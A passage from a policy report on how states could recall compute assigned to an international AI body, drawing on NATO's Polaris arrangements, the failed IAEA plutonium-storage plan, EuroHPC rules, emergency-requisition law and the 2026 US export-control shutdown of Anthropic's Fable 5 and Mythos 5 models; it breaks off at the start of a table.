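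States can also delegate at different times. "Assigned" forces are already under a NATO commander's authority, while "earmarked" forces are promised for later, usually in a crisis or war. In March 1968 Britain's military chiefs noticed that their Polaris submarines were earmarked for NATO's Atlantic commander, while the missiles inside them were assigned to its European commander. The minutes of the Chiefs of Staff Committee (1968) describe this as an anomaly, which the chiefs left for later.

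France provides the clearest case of a member taking its forces back. It left NATO's command structures in 1966, partly because it disagreed with Britain and the United States about nuclear strategy (Kippen, *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*, 2025). NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, but France stayed in the alliance and remained bound by the North Atlantic Treaty. France did not need an emergency clause because it had never given up full command of its forces, and its allies had no practical way to keep French troops under a NATO commander if the French government objected.

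This was a recall in that France took back its forces without leaving the alliance. But France acted over a long-running political disagreement rather than a sudden threat, and it stayed out for decades. The case is good evidence that an alliance can survive a recall by a large member, but not that members will keep recall for emergencies. Britain's retreat to the Channel ports in 1940, when the government took back its troops in the middle of a losing battle, is closer to the emergency Macmillan had in mind.

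Britain also considered using Polaris for purposes far less vital than national survival. From 1965, Harold Wilson's Labour government discussed sending submarines to the Indo-Pacific. China had acquired nuclear weapons, and Britain wanted to keep a meaningful role in the region at lower cost. Ministers dropped the plan in mid-1968, according to Jones and Young's *Polaris, East of Suez*.

### A fleet that no member could take back

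The American alternative was the multilateral force, a fleet that the allies would own together. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) reported plans for about 200 Polaris missiles on 25 or more surface ships, probably converted cargo vessels. Mixed-nationality crews would serve under a NATO flag and in a NATO uniform, and every participant could veto an order to fire. Under the separate arrangement described in the same report, Britain would assign bombers and the United States would assign submarines, and either government could withdraw its own forces for the sake of its supreme national interests.

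In 1960 American officials discussed an offer to place five Polaris submarines with NATO and not withdraw them unless the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, agreed. The United States would give up its right of recall only if the allies accepted a second phase, in which they would buy 100 more missiles, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

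The purpose of the multilateral force was mainly political. The United States would still have held 95% of NATO's nuclear weapons (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*, 2004). Washington wanted to reassure Europeans who doubted its protection, and to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a German bomb. Mixed crews proved workable. For eighteen months from mid-1964, men from seven NATO countries served together on an American warship, the *Claude V. Ricketts* (Priest, *In Common Cause*).

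Politics sank the project. Britain thought it expensive and feared that it would encourage German interest in nuclear weapons. France first tolerated German participation, then threatened in late 1964 to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if it went ahead. The Soviet Union condemned the force as a way of spreading nuclear weapons. (Its leader until that October, Nikita Khrushchev, had privately thought that it might help to keep West Germany from building its own, according to a Polish party record in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018).)

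In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials not to press the allies for a binding agreement (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322*, 1964). *Killing the MLF?*, a study of British policy, argues that Britain deserves some credit for ending the MLF, which many accounts treat as finished in 1964 but which the study says troubled the alliance well into 1966. By then Johnson's staff planned on the assumption that any NATO nuclear force would have no mixed-crew submarines and no nuclear surface fleet (US Department of State, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*). The allies settled for a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, in which they could discuss nuclear plans.

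Britain's main tactic was a counter-proposal, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined British bombers and submarines with American submarines and a smaller mixed-crew element. The proposal put Britain's right of recall in doubt. In a November 1964 debate, the Conservatives, now in opposition, argued for keeping the right to withdraw the force from NATO (Hansard, 1964). The following month one of them asked how many submarines the government would allocate "irrevocably" (Hansard, 1964). Denis Healey, the defence secretary and one of the new force's designers, also told the Americans that they needed to work out how to recover the weapons if NATO collapsed (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1964). The force was never created, and the Nassau exception survived.

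Supporters of the multilateral force were trying to satisfy Germany without alarming France or the Soviet Union. A withdrawal clause would not have helped with that, so the lack of one was not the main reason the force failed, but it was one reason Britain preferred the looser arrangement. Proposals for AI divide along similar lines. Forethought's jointly owned project resembles the mixed-crew fleet, with its shared assets and controls over their use, while the national computing centres in the partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues are closer to Britain's submarines.

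### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Britain has had a nuclear-armed submarine at sea continuously since 1969, according to the Dreadnought Alliance's *60th Anniversary of the Polaris Sales Agreement* (2023), and has never fired one of its missiles in war. Assigning them to NATO therefore takes little away from national use. SIPRI describes two sets of targets, one for NATO and one for Britain, and the same force can serve both plans as long as nobody launches. By contrast, a chip working on the international body's training run can't do national work at the same time, so a state loses the use of its compute every day that it is in the pool.

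Macmillan argued that the words "supreme national interests" in the Nassau agreement hardly restricted Britain, because no government would use such terrible weapons for anything less. The horror of nuclear war thus discouraged abuse of the exception. Compute has many ordinary uses, so a government might be tempted to recall it to help a struggling national company or to get ahead of its partners. If a recall clause used the same wording, the other members would have to rely on that government's restraint, without a similar deterrent.

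The allies also would have lost little if Britain had taken its missiles back, because the American arsenal was so much larger. In the earlier example of five states with 100,000 chips each, one recall would remove a fifth of the pool and might interrupt a training run that needed all the chips. The missile precedent is more relevant to a pool in which one member supplies nearly all the chips, so a small member's recall would make little difference.

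Recalling chips also differs from recalling missiles because the chips may already have helped to produce a model, and either side may hold its weights. A missile leaves no copy with NATO when it returns to national control. The Nassau Agreement has no rule for dividing joint products because the missile force didn't make any.

The location of the chips may matter most. Britain's exception depended on submarines that its own sailors operated. A state that kept its chips in its own data centre, with its own staff and keys, would be in a comparable position for as long as the machines lasted. If the chips were in another member's territory, the state would have to ask the host for them, even if its agreement copied the Nassau clause word for word.

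## Why did the plan to deposit plutonium with the IAEA fail?

Under its founding treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may require a state to deposit plutonium it has no present use for, and must return the plutonium promptly when the state wants it for a permitted use. Between 1978 and 1982, experts from member states tried to turn this rule into a working system called International Plutonium Storage. They produced three rival schemes but could not agree on one. They argued most about whether the Agency could refuse to return plutonium if it doubted what the state would do with it.

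### Deposits and supplies

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as they use uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant can chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and a state can then use it in new reactor fuel or a bomb.

Under Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute, a state may keep as much of this separated plutonium as it needs for research or for specified reactors that already exist or are under construction. The Agency may require the state to deposit any excess, to prevent stockpiling. If the state later asks for the plutonium, the Agency must return it promptly, but only for the same peaceful uses and under the same safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to track nuclear material.

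The terms for recalling plutonium from the IAEA were nearly the opposite of those in Britain's arrangement with NATO. Britain could take its missiles back for anything it judged a supreme national interest. A state could reclaim its deposited plutonium for a research reactor, but not for a national emergency, least of all a military one.

Article IX covers material that a member supplies for the Agency's projects. The member decides how much to offer and may store it at home. The Agency can then tell the member to deliver some of it to another country "without delay". The Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body, decides how to use the material. The supplier can't choose which project receives its material or insist that the Agency keep it separate, and it needs the Board's approval to change the amount on offer. The Agency normally pays for what it takes, so supplying material under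 Article IX is a sale, whereas a state that deposits plutonium under Article XII.A.5 keeps a claim to it.

The deposit rule applies only to projects that the Agency assists and to arrangements where the parties have asked the Agency to apply safeguards. Few Agency projects involved much nuclear material, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. A general system of deposits would therefore need a new agreement among the states that held plutonium.

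### From international ownership to a right of return

The United States had begun with a much more ambitious plan. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own and control uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, so states would have had nothing to recall. According to Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the United States would have destroyed its own nuclear weapons only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and objected that Baruch's inspections would threaten its sovereignty.

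In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a milder plan, in which states would contribute uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to an international agency that would distribute it for peaceful use. Fischer, who took part in negotiating the IAEA Statute and later worked for the Agency, describes this as a pool or bank that would gradually draw down the nuclear powers' stockpiles. The American government saw no point in it unless the Soviet Union contributed too. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg of uranium-235 in 1955, and the United States offered 5,000 kg in 1956. But many members of Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, so that they could choose who received American material, and the IAEA never became a bank.

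The deposit rule caused one of the few serious quarrels at the conference that approved the Statute in 1956. The physicist Homi Bhabha, speaking for India, argued that it would let the Board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the states that accepted the Agency's help. France and Switzerland devised a compromise. In the final text, the state itself names the reactors it needs plutonium for, and the Agency must return deposits promptly. The text doesn't specify who judges whether the state really wants the plutonium for a permitted use before it is returned.

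### Four years and three schemes

The deposit rule went unused for two decades. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the American government grew more worried about civilian plutonium. IAEA staff pointed out in *International Plutonium Management* (1977) that safeguards carefully accounted for plutonium but did not stop a state from stockpiling it. A state with a stockpile could make a bomb much sooner. The staff thought it might be time to use the deposit rule, with conditions of release that treated all states alike and covered plutonium for both domestic use and export.

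In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General convened an expert group to work out a plan. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) reports that the group spent three years on the details of a single scheme. Early in 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, which became known as Alternative B. Three other countries responded with a scheme that was stricter than the original scheme, Alternative A. Turrentine, who worked for the American arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that some participants "broke ranks". The expert group finished its work in October 1982 (IAEA, *The Annual Report for 1982*, 1983) and forwarded all three schemes without recommending any of them.

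Under the strictest scheme Berkhout describes, the IAEA would have controlled all plutonium stocks continuously. A state that wanted some would have had to submit a "statement of use" showing that its purpose was peaceful, and the Agency could have assessed the statement before releasing anything. Under the loosest scheme, states would have voluntarily registered the stocks they considered excess and could have had them back immediately on request. The loosest scheme is presumably the developing countries' Alternative B, and the strictest is presumably the proposal from the three countries that responded to Alternative B. Alternative A lay somewhere between the two.

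The experts also disagreed about what counted as excess. They assumed that states would keep the plutonium they currently needed for reactors, fuel production and research, but a state's needs depended on its plans. Several countries hoped to build breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and can make more of it than they use. Such a country could argue that it needed a large stock well in advance. IAEA staff had already found in 1977 that breeders' future demand for plutonium was difficult or impossible to estimate. A state that planned enough breeders might never have had any excess to deposit.

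The location of the stores was also a problem. The Statute requires the Agency to spread the material it holds so that no country or region has too much of it. But IAEA staff expected most separated plutonium to be in Western Europe, and thought public acceptance would be one of the main obstacles to any regional store. Asked in Parliament in March 1982 whether Britain would become a storage site, the energy minister John Moore replied that the government did not envisage storing any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in Britain (Hansard's *Plutonium storage*). If every country with a reprocessing plant had taken that position, most of the plutonium would have stayed where it was separated.

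### Could the Agency refuse to give plutonium back?

Berkhout calls this the main point of debate. Suppose a state has deposited a tonne of plutonium and asks for all of it back to fuel a new reactor. According to Fischer, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as significant for a bomb, and experienced nuclear powers use half that or less. The tonne is therefore enough for at least 125 bombs.

If the Agency has to return the plutonium, the state that deposited it gives up very little. The state is assured of fuel for its reactor, and someone else guards the plutonium in the meantime. The other members get some warning because the state has to ask for the plutonium back, but the storage agreement gives them no way to act on it. A state could build up a large stock with the Agency's apparent approval and withdraw it all by presenting a plausible reactor plan. It could then leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation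 Treaty with three months' notice, a danger that an expert group described in its report to the IAEA (2005). In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay first published in 1981, Scheinman (2004) made a similar objection to jointly owned reprocessing plants. He thought they would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if members could take the plutonium and use it as they liked, subject only to safeguards.

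If the Agency may refuse to return the plutonium, the other members have a real barrier to withdrawal, but the depositor's reactor depends on a vote. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, so a depositor couldn't block a hostile decision on its own. A mistaken refusal could leave an expensive reactor without fuel.

Governments had some reason to fear that such votes would be political. In September 1982, a month before the expert group finished, the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by two votes, and the British and American delegations walked out. Fischer traces the vote mainly to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor the year before. The vote did not concern plutonium storage, but governments considering handing over their plutonium could see how the members might treat an unpopular state.

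Nearly all American nuclear agreements already required the other country to get Washington's consent before reprocessing fuel of American origin, and Congress tightened the conditions in 1978. If the IAEA could also refuse to release plutonium, a state might need permission twice, first to separate the plutonium and then to use it. This may help explain why developing countries wanted their plutonium returned on request.

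A power to refuse return would have been weaker if the plutonium was stored on the depositor's own territory, because the government could have sent soldiers to take it whatever the Board decided. But a refusal would have made the seizure an open breach, which the Board could have reported to the UN Security Council. If the Board had to return plutonium on request, the government could have recovered it without a breach.

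### Would a better rule have saved the plan?

The plan may have failed because the states that held plutonium had little to gain from depositing it. Berkhout thought plans for international control of plutonium and used fuel failed mainly because governments expected to lose more in sovereignty than they would gain in security. They considered safeguards and their own guards good enough. The group that reported in 2005 gave similar reasons for the failure of earlier nuclear cooperation plans, including weak economic incentives, worries about supply and national pride. In *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, IAEA staff also mentioned the Cold War and mistrust. Turrentine wrote soon after the talks that the remaining problem was to find a system that would attract the countries with separated plutonium. The plan offered them a guarded store and some reassurance for their neighbours,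 and it wasn't clear who would pay for the store.

When talks resumed in 1992, nine countries, with Japan as the chief sponsor, settled for less than international custody. They worked out guidelines under which they would keep their own plutonium but declare their stocks and avoid an undue increase in the number of storage sites. Before any export, both governments would have to be satisfied with the intended use. The others rejected an American proposal for a timetable to reduce civilian stocks. By 1997 the world had a surplus of about 150 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, and Berkhout expected it to keep growing.

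### The same disputes over compute

A treaty that asked states to assign their spare compute would soon lead to the same dispute over what counts as excess. A state that claimed to need its plutonium at least had to point to a reactor, but almost any chip can be put to another use, so a government could honestly say it had none to spare. Asking for a fixed share of each state's compute would avoid that dispute but start another over how much compute each state has.

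For compute, the argument over releasing plutonium becomes an argument over whether the body can refuse a recall when it doubts that there is an emergency. A recalling state could submit something like a statement of use, describing the emergency and the jobs it meant to run. But waiting for a review would harm it more than it would have harmed a plutonium depositor. Reactor operators plan their refuelling well ahead and could usually have waited some weeks for an answer, while a state under cyberattack might need its chips within hours. A treaty that copied Article XII.A.5 would also return chips for medical research or weather forecasting but not for national defence, which is the main reason states would want a right of recall.

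Agreeing on a location might be harder for chips than it was for plutonium. Under the IAEA Statute, plutonium stores would be spread out for safety, so many countries could in principle have hosted one. Frontier training works best on one site, so four of the five states in the earlier example would have to send their chips abroad. Many governments would probably be as reluctant to do that as Britain was to take in other countries' plutonium.

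Under Article IX, the Agency needn't keep each member's material separate. A compute body with the same rule could give a member as much computing as it had deposited, measured in H100 equivalents, on whichever machines were free, without having to break up a particular cluster. But those machines might be in another country, where the member would depend on the host.

### Where plutonium is a poor guide to compute

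The main plutonium isotope used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas AI chips are usually useful for only a few years. If world computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a deposit of chips will shrink to a sixteenth of its original share in three years. A one-year dispute over release would cut that share by about 60%, so slow decisions would hurt depositors much more than they would have under the plutonium plan. But the other members would have less to fear from a state that quietly built up a large deposit over a decade, because most of the chips would be obsolete. Members would have to keep renewing their deposits, perhaps through a yearly declaration like the one in Article IX, under which states tell the Agency each autumn what they will offer the following calendar year.

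The stored plutonium would also have been idle. If one state had withdrawn its deposit, the others might have felt less secure, but their reactors would have kept running. A recall of chips, by contrast, disrupts the pool's work.

Separated plutonium had few civilian uses, so inspectors could check a state's stated use for it against a short list of reactors and laboratories. AI chips have so many civilian uses that a stated use would be much harder to verify. A state could recall its chips to protect its hospitals from a cyberattack and use them for something else a week later. Other members would find that change harder to detect than plutonium missing from a reactor.

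Returning small amounts would also be less dangerous with compute than with plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so the IAEA could hardly have treated any sizeable return as harmless, and the negotiators had no easy cases on which to compromise. A compute body could return a few thousand chips for defensive work without questioning the request, because they would be too few to train a forbidden frontier model.

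Finally, a state that deposited plutonium could only get the same plutonium back, but a compute pool could offer its members more than they put in. A state might accept a limit on recalling its chips that it would never have accepted on its plutonium if it got a share in a model it could not afford to train alone.

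## What must a state control for its recall to work?

For a recall to work, a state needs access to the machines, the keys to operate them, and enough power, spare parts and software to keep them running through the emergency. It also needs a legal right to use the machines, which can be hard to get when companies own most of the world's compute. Even if the state has all of this, a supplier state may be able to block the recall.

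### Four ways to assign compute

A state could give the body its machines, lease them to it, promise it a share of their time, or pay towards machines that the members own together. What the state could recall depends on the arrangement.

If the state transfers ownership of the machines to the body, it can recall them only if the agreement requires the body to return them or sell them back. Any waiting period then matters a great deal. Under the EU's rules for shared supercomputers, the host's computing centre may be able to buy the largest machines at their remaining value, but not in their first five years. At the recent rate of growth, world AI capacity would double six or seven times over those five years.

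A state that leases its machines to the body keeps ownership but gives up their use for a fixed term. To recall them, it has to end the lease early, so the lease must allow this and settle whether the state owes compensation. If the machines are in its own data centre, the state can take them back before any dispute over compensation is resolved. But many governments would rent chips from a cloud company and pass them on to the body, so they could recall only their right to use the chips. If the company then refused to serve a government, that government might win damages in court years later, which would be little use during a cyberattack.

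With a reserved share of machine time, the state keeps the machines and lets the body use them for an agreed part of the day or year. If the machines are in the state's own territory, recall can be very quick, because its operators only have to stop the body's jobs and start others. If the machines are abroad, the state has a claim to machine hours, but it relies on someone else to honour that claim.

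Such a claim could still be valuable. Suppose the five states in the earlier example put all 500,000 chips at one site, and each has a right to 20% of the computing time. A state could use its share as 100,000 chips all year or as the whole cluster for 73 days. If the agreement let it use its hours early in an emergency, it could briefly have five times as many chips as it contributed, but only if the site's operator cooperated.

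A state that contributes money for jointly owned machines has the least to recall, because the body has already spent the money. The state owns a share of machines it can't divide or remove. It might negotiate a refund or priority in the queue, but the agreement would need to include those terms from the start.

### EuroHPC's shared supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments, uses several of these forms. Its machines mainly serve researchers, public bodies and smaller companies. Its rules settle who owns the shared machines and who may use them, which most AI proposals leave open, but they give no member a right of recall.

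Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021), the EU pays part of the cost of each machine and gets a matching share of its time. The host country, a group of countries or a group of companies pays the rest. A "hosting entity", typically a national computing centre, operates the machine. The table includes the AI gigafactories, much larger sites that the EU added to the scheme in January 2026.

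| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU pays towards buying it | When ownership can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking | 50% | After five years at the earliest |
| Mid-range supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking and public authorities from the host country or group | 35% | When the machine has fully depreciated |
| Industrial supercomputer | The Joint Undertaking, alone or with companies | 35% | After four years at the earliest |
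| AI gigafactory | The Joint Undertaking owns any part the EU paid for; a contract settles the rest | 17% | After at least five years, as the contract provides |

Germany's Jupiter is a high-end supercomputer at a research centre in Jülich, and the centre's staff run it. The EU and German public authorities each paid half the cost, but the Joint Undertaking owns the whole machine. Germany therefore has a right to about half of Jupiter's time but no right to remove any of its chips.

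Some contributors' machines are in another country. Belgium and Poland, for example, are among the countries that share LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland. Their governments could ask for more computing time in an emergency, but Finnish staff would have to provide it.

The regulation does have an emergency clause, but only the EU can invoke it. Under this self-judging clause, when the EU asks, the Joint Undertaking's executive director must give direct access to machine time for work that the EU considers essential for emergency services, crisis management, or its security and defence. The clause is in an article about the EU's share of machine time, so it probably doesn't let the EU take the states' hours. A government with its own emergency could use its own hours, but it would have to persuade the EU to make a request to get any of the EU's.

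Outside such emergencies, the 2021 rules directed operators to focus on civilian applications. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) dropped that wording, which gives governments more room to use their computing hours for defence. Most of the machines are still mainly for research, public services and innovation by small companies.

The 2026 regulation also lets a government assign some of its time on a EuroHPC machine to the Joint Undertaking, which is close to the kind of assignment discussed here. The hours then count as the EU's. An administrative arrangement sets how much time the state gives and for how long. The regulation has no procedure for taking the time back early, but it doesn't appear to stop a government from writing one into the arrangement. A government could also offer its hours for a few months at a time and choose not to renew.

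Gigafactories would give governments a smaller share. The EU can pay for up to 17% of the computing equipment or buy machine time of the same value in advance. The participating states must at least match the EU's payment, and a consortium, which may include private companies, covers the rest and runs the site. If a host government paid 17% towards a site with 100,000 chips, it would be entitled to the equivalent of 17,000 of them. Public funders must also approve certain decisions, such as moving critical equipment out of the EU. That would help keep the machines in the EU, but it wouldn't let a government decide how they are used.

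### Where the machines stand

A government can send police or soldiers into a data centre on its own territory, whatever the treaty says. If it also owns the machines and employs the operators, its position is much like Britain's with its submarines. If the international body owns the machines, the government can still seize them, but it may break the law by doing so.

Germany, for example, could physically take over Jupiter within hours, but to do so lawfully it would probably need permission from the EU's Court of Justice or the Joint Undertaking's consent. The regulation applies the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities to the Joint Undertaking. That protocol exempts EU premises from requisition and forbids legal or administrative measures of constraint against EU property without the court's permission.

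Machines in another member state are harder to recall because the host controls entry, electricity and the network connection. The recalling state's engineers might be able to run the machines remotely within hours, whereas dismantling, moving and rebuilding a large cluster could take months. But remote use would require the host to keep the machines powered and connected, and the host might want them for itself. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that British yards were building for the Ottoman Empire, which had already paid for them, and put them into its own navy. A host facing a war or a large cyberattack could seize its neighbours' chips in the same way, particularly if the attack had hit those neighbours too.

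A host may also doubt who is entitled to recall the compute. Venezuela kept gold at the Bank of England, and in 2020 Nicolás Maduro's government sued in London to get it back. Britain had recognised his rival, Juan Guaidó, as interim president, and the gold stayed in London for years while the courts considered who could give the bank instructions. A coup or a disputed election is the kind of emergency in which a government might want its compute back, and the host would then have to decide whose instructions to follow.

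Third, the machines could stand on the body's own premises and have legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention, UN premises are inviolable, and governments may not requisition or confiscate UN property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The same protection could keep a host from seizing other members' machines, so it would suit members that had to send their chips abroad. But a member trying to recall its own machines would also face that immunity, and would need the body's consent unless the treaty waived immunity for recalls in advance.

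Keeping title to the chips would solve only part of this problem. A leased chip wouldn't be the body's property, but officials still couldn't enter the body's building to fetch it. The members could instead keep assigned machines in ordinary national data centres and reserve immunity for the body's offices and records, but the machines would then lose their protection against a host state that wanted to take them.

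Immune premises still depend on the host state for electricity. In its 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN, the United States promised to use its powers to keep the site supplied with public services and, if they were interrupted, to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential American agencies. A compute body might find such a promise harder to get, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts and a government short of power would also have to supply hospitals and water pumps.

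### Keys, staff and spare parts

Operators control a cluster through administrator accounts, encryption keys and the software that assigns jobs to chips. If the body holds all of these, a state that takes the building can't yet use the cluster. Its engineers would have to erase the machines and reinstall the system software, which could take days or longer on a large cluster, and they would lose any data they couldn't decrypt. If the chips accept only software digitally signed by the body, reinstalling might not work.

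A state can protect its ability to recall its compute by keeping its own administrator account and a tested copy of the software. It would also need enough of its own staff who know the cluster, because other governments could call their nationals home. It would help if these staff practised once a year by stopping the international body's jobs on part of the cluster and running national ones. Other members may well object to the account, because the state could also use it to divert chips secretly.

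A state without spare parts or the manufacturer's help would have trouble training a large model for long, because large clusters break down often. Meta reported that its 2024 training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers deal with this by restarting from saved copies of the model and replacing the faulty parts.

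Running an existing model is easier than training a new one, because small groups of chips work independently and losing one group does little harm to the others. A state that recalled its chips for cyber-defence could probably keep most of them working for months without outside help. As with Britain and its American-supplied missiles, the effects of a break with the supplier would come later.

### Compute that companies own

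A government that wants to use private compute needs one power to put it into the pool and another to take it out. Emergency laws are a poor basis for putting it in, because the compute would stay in the pool for years in ordinary times. The government would have to pass a new law or, more simply, buy capacity from the companies. Its contracts would have to let it assign the capacity to the body and reclaim it ahead of the companies' other customers.

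If the contract didn't cover an emergency, the government might requisition the machines. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Disruption of money, energy or communications can count as a threat to welfare, so a severe cyberattack could qualify. The regulations must be urgent and necessary, and Parliament has to approve them within seven days of receiving them. They last for 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones. These powers may be enough to defend banks and hospitals against an attack, but they would be an awkward basis for a training run that took several months.

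The American Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of their other work. A cloud company would keep its machines but have to serve the government first. Congress has to renew this power periodically. The act also allowed requisition until that part lapsed in 1953. A president who acted without Congress would risk losing in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 after he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled two months after the seizure that he had no authority to do it.

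National laws of this kind are also limited by geography. British ministers could requisition an American company's data centre in Wales, and might then face a claim for compensation, but not its data centre in Ireland. A cloud data centre usually has other customers too, and some may be the hospitals and banks the government is trying to protect, so the government would need to know beforehand which jobs it could safely stop.

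### The Fable 5 shutdown

A supplier state can obstruct a recall even if it holds none of the machines. It can refuse to license replacement chips, or forbid its companies to provide repairs, software or models.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. The company gave Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, while Fable had additional safeguards and was open to the public. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 covered both. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the letter required the company to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

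The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (quoted in Financial Express, *Fable 5 is back*), so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. The company's other models stayed online.

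The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

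Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos, which allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the company had agreed to work with officials on standards for future models and had said it would let federal authorities test them before release. It had also built a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also stopped some harmless coding requests.

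Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Ghaffary and Eastland mention doubts about whether the law allows this use. Those doubts didn't help foreign users, because Anthropic complied before negotiating, as most companies probably would.

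If one of the five states had recalled its chips on 13 June to fight off a cyberattack, intending to use Mythos through Anthropic's service, it would have had 100,000 chips and no access to the model. A copy of the model weights on its own machines would have kept working, though using it might have violated American law. If a multinational body based in the United States had received a similar order against its own model, most of its staff couldn't have used the model, since they would presumably be foreign nationals.

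The case is weaker evidence about chips, because Anthropic ran the models as an online service and could turn them off from its own offices. The US government had no comparable way to turn off a cluster in another government's data centre.

### American rules on chips already abroad

The United States has nevertheless begun to regulate how foreign data centres use American chips they already have. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence above about 760 H100 equivalents and covers customers from China and other restricted countries, such as Iran and Lebanon.

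The rule can apply long after the chips are sold. Before a foreign data centre starts using its chips for restricted customers, the owner or operator must get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

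American officials count linked data centres together, so an international pool couldn't stay under the limit by splitting its work among five national sites. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models for companies from restricted countries. The pool might therefore need a licence even if no Chinese company used its machines directly.

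Most recalls wouldn't trigger the rule. The Canadian government could use chips in Canada to defend Canadian hospitals without asking Washington, but it would need US permission to give a Chinese company a few thousand of them. Replacing chips would be a more common problem, because the rule also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except where the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. If Brazil's recalled chips began to fail, its government would have to apply to the United States for new ones.

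The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. American officials had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A court might therefore narrow the rule. But a state designing a recall right today should still expect the United States to claim some control over how American chips are used after they are sold, and should plan for the list of restricted uses to grow.

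The United States has also held back at times. When it tightened the licensing of chips for Chinese companies outside China in May 2026, it neither told data centres to stop using the chips nor cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A ban on servicing would take effect more slowly than the Fable order, but it would soon affect a state trying to train a model on recalled chips.

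### A checklist for a recall right

These questions apply to any agreement that promises a member its compute back. A bad answer to any of the first five could make a recall fail in a fast-moving emergency. The others mostly affect how long the recalled compute would stay useful.

1. What would the state get back: particular machines, a number of H100 equivalents, hours on a shared cluster, or money?
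2. Could its officials enter the data centre tonight without asking another government or the body? If not, who has to let them in, and might that government want the machines for itself?
3. Does the body own the machines or the building, and has it waived its immunity for a recall?
4. Do the state's own staff have a working administrator account, the encryption keys and a copy of the system software? When did they last practise using them?
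5. If a company owns the machines, which contract or law lets the government move other customers off them? How quickly does it take effect, and when does it expire?
6. How long could the cluster run on the power and spare parts available inside the country?
7. Which model would the state run, and could a foreign government or company turn it off?
8. Has the supplier state agreed in writing to emergency use of the chips, including repairs and replacements? An export licence that covers only the body's projects may not be enough.
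9. How many hours would pass between the decision to recall and the first useful job? The state should measure this in a drill, including the time its lawyers need.

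## How should a treaty say when a state may recall its compute?

A treaty could let a state recall its compute as soon as its government declares an emergency, or it could require the state to give notice, submit to a review, or win a vote first. Looser clauses get chips to a state under attack in time, while stricter ones make it harder for a state to use an emergency as an excuse for a recall. A clause can do some of both by letting a state recall a small amount immediately and setting stricter conditions for larger recalls.

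| Type of clause | Who decides | Likely wait | Closest precedent |
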